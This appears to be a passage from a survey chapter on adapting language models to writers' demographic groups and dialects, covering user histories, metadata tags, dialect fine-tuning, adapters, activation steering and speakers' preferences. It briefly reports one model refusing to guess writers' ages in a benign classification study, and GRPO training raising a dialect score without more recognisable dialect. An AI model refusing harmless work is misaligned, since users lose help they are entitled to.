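Larger models can take in a person's earlier text directly, without a special user state. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model predicted a review's star rating, or the opinion or sentiment in a tweet. In one test, they put the earlier texts in the prompt of the chat version. In another, they fine-tuned the base model for each task with or without the earlier texts. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to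 100.

| Task | Prompt without history | Prompt with history | Fine-tuned without history | Fine-tuned with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 61.1 | 59.7 | 66.4 | 67.5 |
| Business reviews | 59.2 | 60.3 | 70.9 | 74.4 |
| Book reviews | 60.2 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.7 | 61.2 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Opinion in tweets | 68.4 | 70.4 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 65.8 | 64.8 | 76.4 | 76.1 |

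Adding a person's history to the prompt helped on three tasks and hurt on the other three. After fine-tuning, the history helped on all four kinds of review. Performance on the tweets dropped, but the drops were not statistically significant, and at least half of those authors had no earlier tweets in the data. So a model may need training to use a writer's history well.

A writer's history can also mislead the model. One Yelp user had written many long complaints and then praised a Chinese restaurant, giving it four stars. The fine-tuned model predicted four stars from that review alone, but one star when it was also given the user's earlier reviews.

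### Whether demographic information explains the gains

Further training on social media text lowered GPT-2's loss by 1.15 nats per token. Using writers' histories in HaRT then lowered it by less than a quarter as much. When a study adapts a model to a group by training it on new text, the improvement may come from the model learning that kind of text rather than learning about the group.

Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, adapted models to writers' age and gender by training them further on text and teaching them to predict the writer's category. With a multilingual model, this improved classification in English, German, French and Danish. But when they controlled for the kind of text and for how well the model already handled the language, they found that the gains did not come from information about age or gender.

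The 2024 comparison by Soni and colleagues includes some of the English results for identifying the topic of reviews by people under 35. A BERT model trained further on blog posts scored 68.4, and one that had also learned to predict age scored 69.3. The GPT-2 model trained on social media, with no information about writers, scored 69.8. A hotel review is about a hotel regardless of who wrote it, so knowing the writer's age may not help much with this task. It could help more with predicting the next word.

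Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, ran the control with shuffled demographics that the Reddit experiment lacked. Their models predict whether a particular person will consider a comment hateful, so the demographic information describes a reader instead of the writer. On one split of the data, the AUC was 64.7% with the text alone, 64.5% with shuffled demographics and 66.0% with the real ones, so the gain depended on the demographics being correct. On another split, where the text alone gave 92.3%, the real demographics added nothing.

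To find out what made the difference, Cai and Zafarani split one dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways. Demographic information tended to help more when people agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments, because agreement in training makes a group's pattern easier to learn and disagreement in testing leaves more for demographics to explain. The information also tended to help more when the test readers' combinations of attributes had appeared in training, though the correlation was weak (0.16 with three possible labels and 0.08 with two). This could put small groups at a disadvantage, since their combinations are the most likely to be missing.

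The way demographics were added also affected the results. When Cai and Zafarani put a reader's demographics in the prompt of a model with no training for the task, the AUC fell in five of six tests. Their method first makes a prediction from the text alone, then adds a demographic correction that is larger when that prediction is less certain. It raised the AUC in all four comparisons with text-only models, by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points. A similar design might suit language models, which have the least information about the writer at the start of a text and could rely less on a demographic label as the text goes on.

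### Labelling documents during pretraining

In recent work on pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, researchers label documents instead of people. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each web page's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a page's topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) likewise found that only fine-grained labels made training faster.

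Both studies judged the labels by average performance, which can hide a benefit to a small group. If a label lowered the loss by 0.5 nats per token for a group that wrote 1% of the text, the average would fall by only 0.005. These results therefore don't rule out a benefit to small groups from demographic labels such as "young" or "Asia", which are also coarse.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) measured results for separate groups of documents. They trained models on English-language news from 18 countries and put each article's web address, country and continent before its text. In models with 1 billion parameters, these tags lowered perplexity on news from every continent. The groups are places of publication, so they differ in topics and house styles as well as in local English.

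The researchers also trained a second type of 1-billion-parameter model with and without tags, then tested both ways on 1,000 articles. They calculated perplexity on the words of each article, excluding the tags.

| Training | Tested with tags | Tested without tags |
|---|---|---|
| With tags | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| Without tags | 9.85 | 9.97 |

Using tags in both training and testing lowered the loss by 0.07 nats per token compared with using none, or about 17 nats over a 250-token article. Africa supplied 15% of the articles, so a continent label could lower an ideal model's total loss on an African article by at most −ln 0.15, or 1.9 nats. The tags must therefore do more than identify the continent. A web address also identifies the newspaper, and a model trained with only the address did almost as well as one trained with all the tags. Country or continent tags alone helped less.

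Mukherjee and colleagues also compared pooled models with models trained on one continent's news. With tags, the 1-billion-parameter pooled model did almost as well on each continent's articles as that continent's own model. As in the Yelp experiment, the total amount of training was fixed, so the pooled model trained on much less text from each continent. The remaining difference therefore doesn't show that other continents' news did any harm.

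Tags could not make up for missing text. When the researchers left a continent's text out of training, perplexity on news from that continent rose whether or not the model used tags. Similarly, a group label can help a model choose which habits to apply, but only if the model has already learned those habits from the group's writing.

Labels in the prompt can also change a model's answers. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draft questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and kept 1,700 that passed their checks. Each question came with two countries that have different answers. They then counted how often a model shifted towards the right answer for each country when the country in the prompt changed. A 3-billion-parameter model trained without tags did so for 21.4% of the pairs, and one trained with tags did so for 24.1%. Most of the effect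 therefore came from stating the country in the prompt, and training with tags added a little more.

### When the system gets the writer's group wrong

Most users don't state their group, so a developer might have a model predict it. A wrong prediction can leave the user worse off than no prediction. In the two-word example, text from a writer in group B has a perplexity of 4.77 under the pooled model, 1.38 under a model given the correct group, and 8.03 under a model given group A instead.

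Mistakes matter even more for the majority in this example, because the pooled model already serves it well. If the model treats every label as certain, labels must be right about 99% of the time to lower the average loss for writers in A, but only 30% of the time for writers in B. A model would rely on labels less if it were trained on labels with a realistic error rate, or if it were given a probability for each group instead of one answer. Dialect adapters, which are add-on modules that each serve one variety, carry the same risk if software decides which module to use.

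Current models can be confidently wrong about a writer's age. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to identify which was written by a 17-year-old boy, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right.

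| Model | Correct matches | Boy's answer attributed to an adult | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 8% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 29% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 90% | 88% |

The boy's answer was formal and cautious, and the weaker models usually classified it as an adult's. A system that adapted to this guess would predict his next words from the habits of much older people. The developer couldn't use the model's confidence to catch the mistake, because for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, confidence tended to be higher when the guess was wrong.

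The task was also easier than it would be in a real product, because the models only had to choose among three possible writers. When Lee asked for an age without giving options, the best model got the boy's age right only 33% of the time, and three models never did.

Telling a model about the setting could make its matches less accurate. When Lee added that the answers came from a community-college biology exam, Claude's share of correct matches fell from 94% to 69%. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes refused to guess, and 12 of its 15 refusals came after it was given this information. Its share of correct matches rose from 63% to 84% after a reminder that people adapt their style to their reader.

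These rates don't show how often models misjudge age in general, because Lee used only three texts and the boy's answer runs against the usual association between formality and age. Lee also didn't compare the models with people, who might find the task just as hard. But group labels serve unusual writers worst, even when the labels are correct.

Wrong tags also lowered accuracy in the news experiment. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced the correct tags with wrong ones for a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the questions, and accuracy fell as that share rose.

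### People who would rather not say

A model that relies on labels can work less well for people who withhold them. In the news experiment, the model trained with tags had a perplexity of 10.45 when it received none, compared with 9.97 for a model that had never used them. If demographic labels worked the same way, users who kept their details private would get worse predictions than they do now.

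Developers can avoid much of this by including unlabelled text in training. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* leaves out the web addresses for the last 10% of training so that the finished model also works without them. Welch and colleagues gave "unknown" its own word matrix, and perplexity fell for all four unknown categories.

Their largest gain was for users of unknown religion, from 122.3 to 109.1. They suggest that people who share other details but not their religion may write differently from those who state it. But the figure is doubtful. The starting value is the same as for unknown gender, which may be a copying error, and a fall of 11% for about a third of the users is hard to reconcile with falls of 3.3% to 3.5% in every age category.

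Even if the figure is right, a label of "unknown" carries information about the user. People who never mentioned their religion on Reddit may differ from people who refuse to enter it in an app, so what a model learned from the first group may not suit the second. Hiding the labels of randomly chosen writers during training would give the model a more neutral default.

Using a person's earlier text avoids asking for their demographic group, but it requires more personal data and makes the writer easier to profile. In the 2024 comparison, the correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.84 for GPT-2 trained on social media and 0.87 for HaRT. In the 2026 study, fine-tuning Llama on people's histories raised the correlation from 0.88 to 0.92. Welch and colleagues warn that others could use methods like theirs for surveillance, and they oppose such uses. In the 2026 study, Soni and colleagues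 mention running smaller models locally as one way to keep sensitive text under the user's control.

Consent can be a problem for the research itself. The writers in Lee's study signed their answers as part of a class activity, before Lee thought of using the answers for research. Lee has no record that the writers consented to this use. Lee is now asking for their consent and promises to remove the text of anyone who declines.

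The risk of stereotyping depends on how the model uses the label. A phone keyboard uses it to predict the user's own words, and the user can ignore a bad suggestion. A chatbot might also use it to shape its replies. Associating "health" with video games for young users could improve a keyboard's suggestions but spoil a chatbot's answer to a young person asking about an illness. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that building demographics into word vectors could make bias worse.

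Developers could test for this with paired questions like those in the news experiment, where a correct answer had to change with the country. The answer to a mathematics problem, however, should stay the same when only the user's stated religion changes.

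## Further training on one group's text or dialect

If a model hasn't learned a group's language habits well enough for a label to help, a developer can train it further on that group's text instead of training a new model.

| Method | What it needs | What changes in the model | Effect on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Millions of tokens of the group's ordinary text | All the parameters | Performance can fall, because everyone uses the changed model |
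| Adapter | Examples in the dialect, often paired with standard versions | A small added module, while the original parameters stay fixed | None while the module is off |
| Fine-tuning on dialect examples | Thousands of prompts with replies in the dialect | All the parameters, or an adapter | Everyone may get replies in the dialect |
| Activation steering | Pairs of sentences in the two varieties | No parameters, only the internal activations as the model runs | None while steering is off |

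### Continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Continued pretraining is further next-word training on new text. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) used it as the first stage in adapting three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The text came from the International Corpus of English, which samples speech and writing from many English-speaking places. After cleaning, it contained about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, most of them from formal or semi-formal language. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions with replies in standard English.

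The table shows scores on a set of language-understanding tasks in Standard American English (SAE) and on the same tasks after a program converted them into African American English (AAE).

| Model | Variety | Original model | After continued pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | SAE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| | AAE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 8B | SAE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
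| | AAE | 43.2 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 4B | SAE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| | AAE | 52.8 | 42.3 | 43.7 |

Continued pretraining lowered every score. Fine-tuning brought the AAE scores back to the original level or higher in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. The gap between the varieties shrank in all three models, but only Qwen improved substantially on AAE. In the other two, the gap shrank mostly because SAE scores fell. Llama gained only 0.6 points on AAE and lost 3.6 on SAE, and Gemma got worse on both.

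Fine-tuning alone could have produced even Qwen's gain, because the benchmark results include no model that had the same fine-tuning without the continued pretraining on the new text. The corpus also isn't a source of AAE, so these scores measure whether exposure to many varieties helps a model handle another one. On sentiment and sarcasm tests in British, Indian and Australian English, which the corpus does cover, Qwen again improved, while Llama and Gemma ended up with mixed or lower scores.

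Overtraining could explain some of the damage. The researchers report 64,000 training steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size is 512 passages, each model went over the corpus well over 100 times, even if the passages averaged only 100 tokens. If it is 512 tokens, each model went over the corpus less than twice.

Continued pretraining can lower a model's perplexity without teaching it the dialect any better. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested this with Québec French. Leaving literary text out of the training data lowered perplexity on held-out text, but the models then failed to learn the dialect's expressions, because literature was the main source of regional vocabulary. Literary text is hard to predict, so perplexity can fall just because the text has become easier.

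Average scores can also mislead. A model trained only on formal Québec text improved on the dialect tests overall, but its accuracy on one French question-answering test fell from 56.2% to 37.7%. If that test has only yes and no answers, like the English test it is named after, 37.7% is worse than guessing. In that case, the model may have started to favour one answer, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the questions.

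### Why understanding and writing came apart

Painter and colleagues also tried to make the models write in Australian, Indian or Northern British English. They used a program to convert 11,800 to 18,400 standard replies into each variety, then fine-tuned a separate model on each set. They then applied several forms of preference training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to prefer the converted reply to the standard original. In another method, GRPO, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Dialect features made up 80% of the score, and keeping the meaning made up the rest.

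Continued pretraining and fine-tuning accounted for most of the changes in benchmark scores. GRPO changed the score on the AAE tasks by at most 1.3 points in any of the nine dialect models. But neither continued pretraining nor ordinary fine-tuning made the models write in dialect. In Indian English, where the effect was easiest to measure, dialect markers were almost absent until the models trained on replies containing them.

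The benchmarks could not detect this change because they mostly test a model's ability to choose a label. A model can recognise a complaint written in Northern British English without ever writing "me" for "my". The replies it writes depend on those it was trained on, which in ordinary fine-tuning are in standard English.

Two speakers of each variety compared Llama's answers to 25 casual questions after dialect fine-tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-tuned model's answers more dialectal 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English they did so 48% of the time, no better than chance. The reported 28% agreement between the two Indian English judges is inconsistent with their votes. If 36 of their 50 votes went to the dialect model, they must have agreed on at least 11 of the 25 questions, or 44%.

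GRPO raised the dialect score without making the writing more recognisable. The score came from a classifier that estimates the probability of each feature and combines them as

dialect score = ln(1 + sum of the feature probabilities)

For Llama, GRPO raised the classifier's average sum from roughly 3.7 features per reply to 3.9. But clear markers, such as "informations" or "I am understanding", fell from 1.51 to 1.24 per 1,000 tokens, as counted by a separate program. A model can raise this sum by making many features look slightly more likely, without producing one that a reader would notice. DPO lowered the sum but raised clear markers to 1.77 per 1,000 tokens, and judges of Indian and Northern British English most often chose the DPO model's answers as the most dialectal.

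### Adapters

An adapter leaves the original model intact. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large matrix W in the model:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, about 0.4% of that total. Training changes only the numbers in B and A, so a developer can store a separate adapter for each dialect and remove it when serving other users.

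Researchers first used dialect adapters to help models understand dialect input. TADA and HyperLoRA, both from 2023, did this for language-understanding tasks. HyperLoRA was meant to work even for dialects absent from its training. LoRDD, from 2025, helped a model predict the target word in conversations about a word game. Painter and colleagues point out that none of these studies tested whether a model could reply in a dialect.

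### When a model changes a writer's dialect

A model that continues a user's text has to write in the user's dialect, or it will change the user's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether models keep the dialect, using 17,479 AAE tweets and their SAE translations by Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers split each version into an opening and a continuation, then measured perplexity for all four combinations of AAE or SAE opening with AAE or SAE continuation.

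All six models favoured the SAE continuation after either opening. On the test tweets, perplexity ranged from 15.5 to 56.3 for SAE continuations of SAE openings and from 67.7 to 142.8 for AAE continuations of AAE openings. The paper concludes that the models adapt to SAE openings but not to AAE ones.

That conclusion needs a different comparison. AAE continuations could have higher perplexity everywhere because their spelling is less predictable, or because machine translation made the SAE versions unusually plain. To see whether a model adapts, one should ask how far an AAE opening shifts its preference towards AAE:

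shift = [ln P(a | A) − ln P(s | A)] − [ln P(a | S) − ln P(s | S)]

Here A and S are the AAE and SAE openings, and a and s are the continuations. Any unpredictability an AAE continuation has after both openings cancels out.

The paper's multiple-choice test allows a rough version of this comparison. Each model had to choose which of two continuations better followed an opening.

| Model | Chose AAE after an SAE opening | Chose AAE after an AAE opening |
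|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 20.9% | 40.1% |
| Phi-3 | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Small | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| Llama 70B | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 27B | 33.8% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 50.6% | 50.5% |

Five of the six models adapted to an AAE opening by choosing AAE more often, but four of those five still chose SAE most of the time, which is what would matter to someone using autocomplete.

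The percentages depend on where the researchers cut the sentences. When they cut at the midpoint, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation after 60.1% of AAE openings, up from 40.1%. The researchers explain that when the cuts in the two versions don't line up, a continuation from the other version can repeat or omit words, which makes models less likely to choose it. They therefore rely more on log probabilities, which favoured SAE overall wherever they cut the sentences.

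### Steering a model towards AAE

The same researchers then tried activation steering. They ran 7,000 pairs of openings through each model and averaged the difference between its internal activations for the AAE and SAE versions. This gave a direction, v, for each layer. To find the layers that mattered most, they scrambled the model's input at the AAE features and restored one layer's normal activations at a time. They chose the four layers whose restoration did most to bring back a preference for AAE. As the model runs, the method changes each of these layers' activations from h to

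h′ = h + βwv

where w is larger for more important layers and β sets the overall strength.

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) uses a similar method for Arabic dialects. It averages the model's activations over a reply instead of an opening, so the resulting direction reflects how the model writes a dialect more than how it reads one.

Steering made the models choose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Training a LoRA adapter on AAE continuations raised the rate by only 6 to 12 points. Steering also made the models label the sentiment of tweets more consistently. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 86% of the time, up from 74%.

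The effect on prediction was smaller. Perplexity on AAE continuations fell by between 3.5% and 13.3%. Phi-4 improved the most, from 123.9 to 107.4, or 0.14 nats per token. Its loss was still 1.35 nats higher on AAE than on SAE, down from 1.53. Some of the remaining gap may be a difference in entropy, which steering can't remove.

Steering was also on during the SAE tests, so they show what would happen if a developer applied it to everyone. SAE perplexity rose by less than 5% in five models and by 19% in Phi-3. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics rose or fell by at most 2.5 points, which is within sampling error.

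Stronger steering could make a model choose AAE more often while predicting it less well. At the highest setting, Phi-4 chose AAE continuations 70% of the time in a validation test, up from 38%. But its perplexity rose from 121.9 to 140.3 on AAE and from 26.5 to 45.2 on SAE. A developer who chose the setting only by how often the model picked AAE would have served both groups worse.

At the chosen settings, steering improved the writing. Three native AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 openings without knowing which were which. In 73% of judgements they found that the steered continuation matched the dialect better, and in 10% they preferred the ordinary one. They flagged 5% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones.

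### Recognising which dialect someone is using

Someone or something has to decide when to switch on adapters or steering. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could name the variety of English in a conversation. For the test, language models rewrote American English conversations in eight other national varieties, following rules that native linguists had checked. The content stayed the same, so the 17 models couldn't rely on place names or currencies.

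Accuracy rose with model size before levelling off at about 70%. The largest model sizes are uncertain because the researchers had to guess them for the Claude models. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Canadian English was especially hard to identify. Claude Opus 4.1 labelled it correctly 33% of the time and as American 31% of the time.

Smaller models scored lower on longer conversations, even though a longer text contains more clues. Oh and colleagues found that the scoring method caused this. A short conversation often fits several varieties, any of which counts as correct, while a long one usually fits only one.

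| Strategy | Accuracy with 1 turn | Accuracy with 8 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 31% | 22% |
| Always answer "British" | 37% | 26% |
| Qwen 8B | 34% | 33% |

Qwen's accuracy fell slightly, but its lead over random guessing grew from 3 points to 11, so longer context did help it, as the theory of an ideal pooled model predicts. This test is also harder than detecting a difference between two dialects. Yang could tell AAE from SAE almost perfectly from models' activations, but a model's activations may differ between two varieties even when the model can't name them.

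Fine-tuning Qwen on the rewritten conversations raised its accuracy on one-turn conversations to 93%. Much of the gain did not carry over to real conversations and letters from six countries, where accuracy rose from 39% to 58%. Accuracy on Indian English rose from 44% to 90%, but accuracy on Irish English fell from 31% to 29%, partly because the model treated the word "wee" as a sign of Scottish English. Training the model to choose a reply in the right dialect also made it better at naming dialects, but training it to name dialects made it worse at choosing replies.

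### What speakers want

Training a model to predict a dialect better also makes imitation easier, because the model writes from the same probabilities. A small shortfall limits how well anyone could tell its text from the group's own. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

best possible detection accuracy ≤ ½ + ½√(KL / 2)

when half the texts are real. Here KL is the shortfall in nats over the whole text. A shortfall of 0.02 nats on a short message would limit any detector to 55% accuracy. Such a model could help an AAE speaker write a text message, and it could also help someone else pose as an AAE speaker.

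Many speakers do not want a chatbot to copy every feature of their dialect. The linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues judged that, depending on the dialect, models should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in a widely used database of English varieties. One feature they thought models should avoid is the filler "like". In a separate test, speakers of six varieties preferred replies limited to the approved features in 81% of comparisons and preferred replies with more dialect features in 4%. The preference was weaker among speakers of Indian English, who judged 41% of pairs about equal.

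Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE when they would want a model to use it. Participants could choose always standard English, always AAE, automatic detection, a setting they could change, or no preference. Most favoured standard English or a setting they controlled. They preferred standard English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to automatic detection for autocomplete in text messages. A single rule for all products would therefore suit them badly. Users may not want a model to correct AAE in their text messages, or to use it unasked when replying to a customer.

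The researchers also had 228 Black Americans rate continuations of interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Opening | Writer of the continuation | Contains AAE features | Sounds like a Black American | Sounds like mockery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Original speaker | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 |
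| | GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| | Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 |
| Tweet | Original writer | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 |
| | Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| | Mixtral | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as the human text. But the models were told to use AAE and given examples to copy, whereas the people were just talking or tweeting. Scoring higher than real speakers on AAE features may be a sign of exaggeration, as the researchers acknowledge. Raters leaned slightly towards calling Llama's tweet continuations mockery, a statistically significant difference from the original tweets. The averages also hide the worst cases, such as a Mixtral continuation that respelled ordinary words throughout, with "tuh" for "to" and "mah" for "my".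 A rater strongly agreed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans' speech.
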